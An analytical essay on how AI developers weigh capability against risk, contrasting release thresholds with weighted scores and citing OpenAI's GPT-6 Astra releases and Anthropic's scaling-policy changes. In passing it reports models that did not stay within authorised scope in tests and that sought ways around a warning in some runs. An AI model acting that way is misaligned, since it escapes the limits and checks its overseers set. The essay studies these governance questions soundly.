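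GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it saw that the model could reach that level. OpenAI also restricted internal use of Astra and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and adding monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. The company limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. The threshold therefore led OpenAI to offer two versions of the service with different levels of capability and risk, instead of making a single decision about whether to release the model.

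In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Whatever capability the model had gained did not make up for this failure. OpenAI seems to have applied a threshold, though a weighted sum with enough weight on alignment could have led to the same decision. If there is a threshold, a model can meet it despite some failures, since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, looked for a way around a warning in 19% of runs in one low-stakes test, down from 64% for Sol.

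Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also keeps capability from offsetting catastrophic risk. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't extend the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low with the safeguards in place. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but still released Fable 5.1. Under a threshold, both ratings count the same if both are acceptable, whereas a weighted sum would have counted the higher rating as a loss.

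Thresholds prevent compensation only to the extent that someone can measure whether a model has crossed them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a discussion of Anthropic's February 2026 system card, thezvi complains that the model had saturated the formal tests and that the company then proceeded on "vibes". A test that every new model passes can't show how far past the line a model is, so the decision depends on the judgment of the company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", and someone has to decide how many systems that means and how well protected they must be.

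Anyone with the component results can recalculate the Artificial Analysis index and check which model came first, and a buyer can act on the answer. This is an advantage of a single score, since outsiders can't recalculate a release decision in the same way. But the index doesn't measure serious harm.

The company that sets a threshold can also change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rule now depends partly on competitors' progress, so the same model with the same safeguards could require a pause when Anthropic is well ahead but not when a rival has caught up.

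One argument for such a condition is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company adopts the condition, it no longer requires anyone to pause when competition is closest, because two developers who are level both lack a significant lead.
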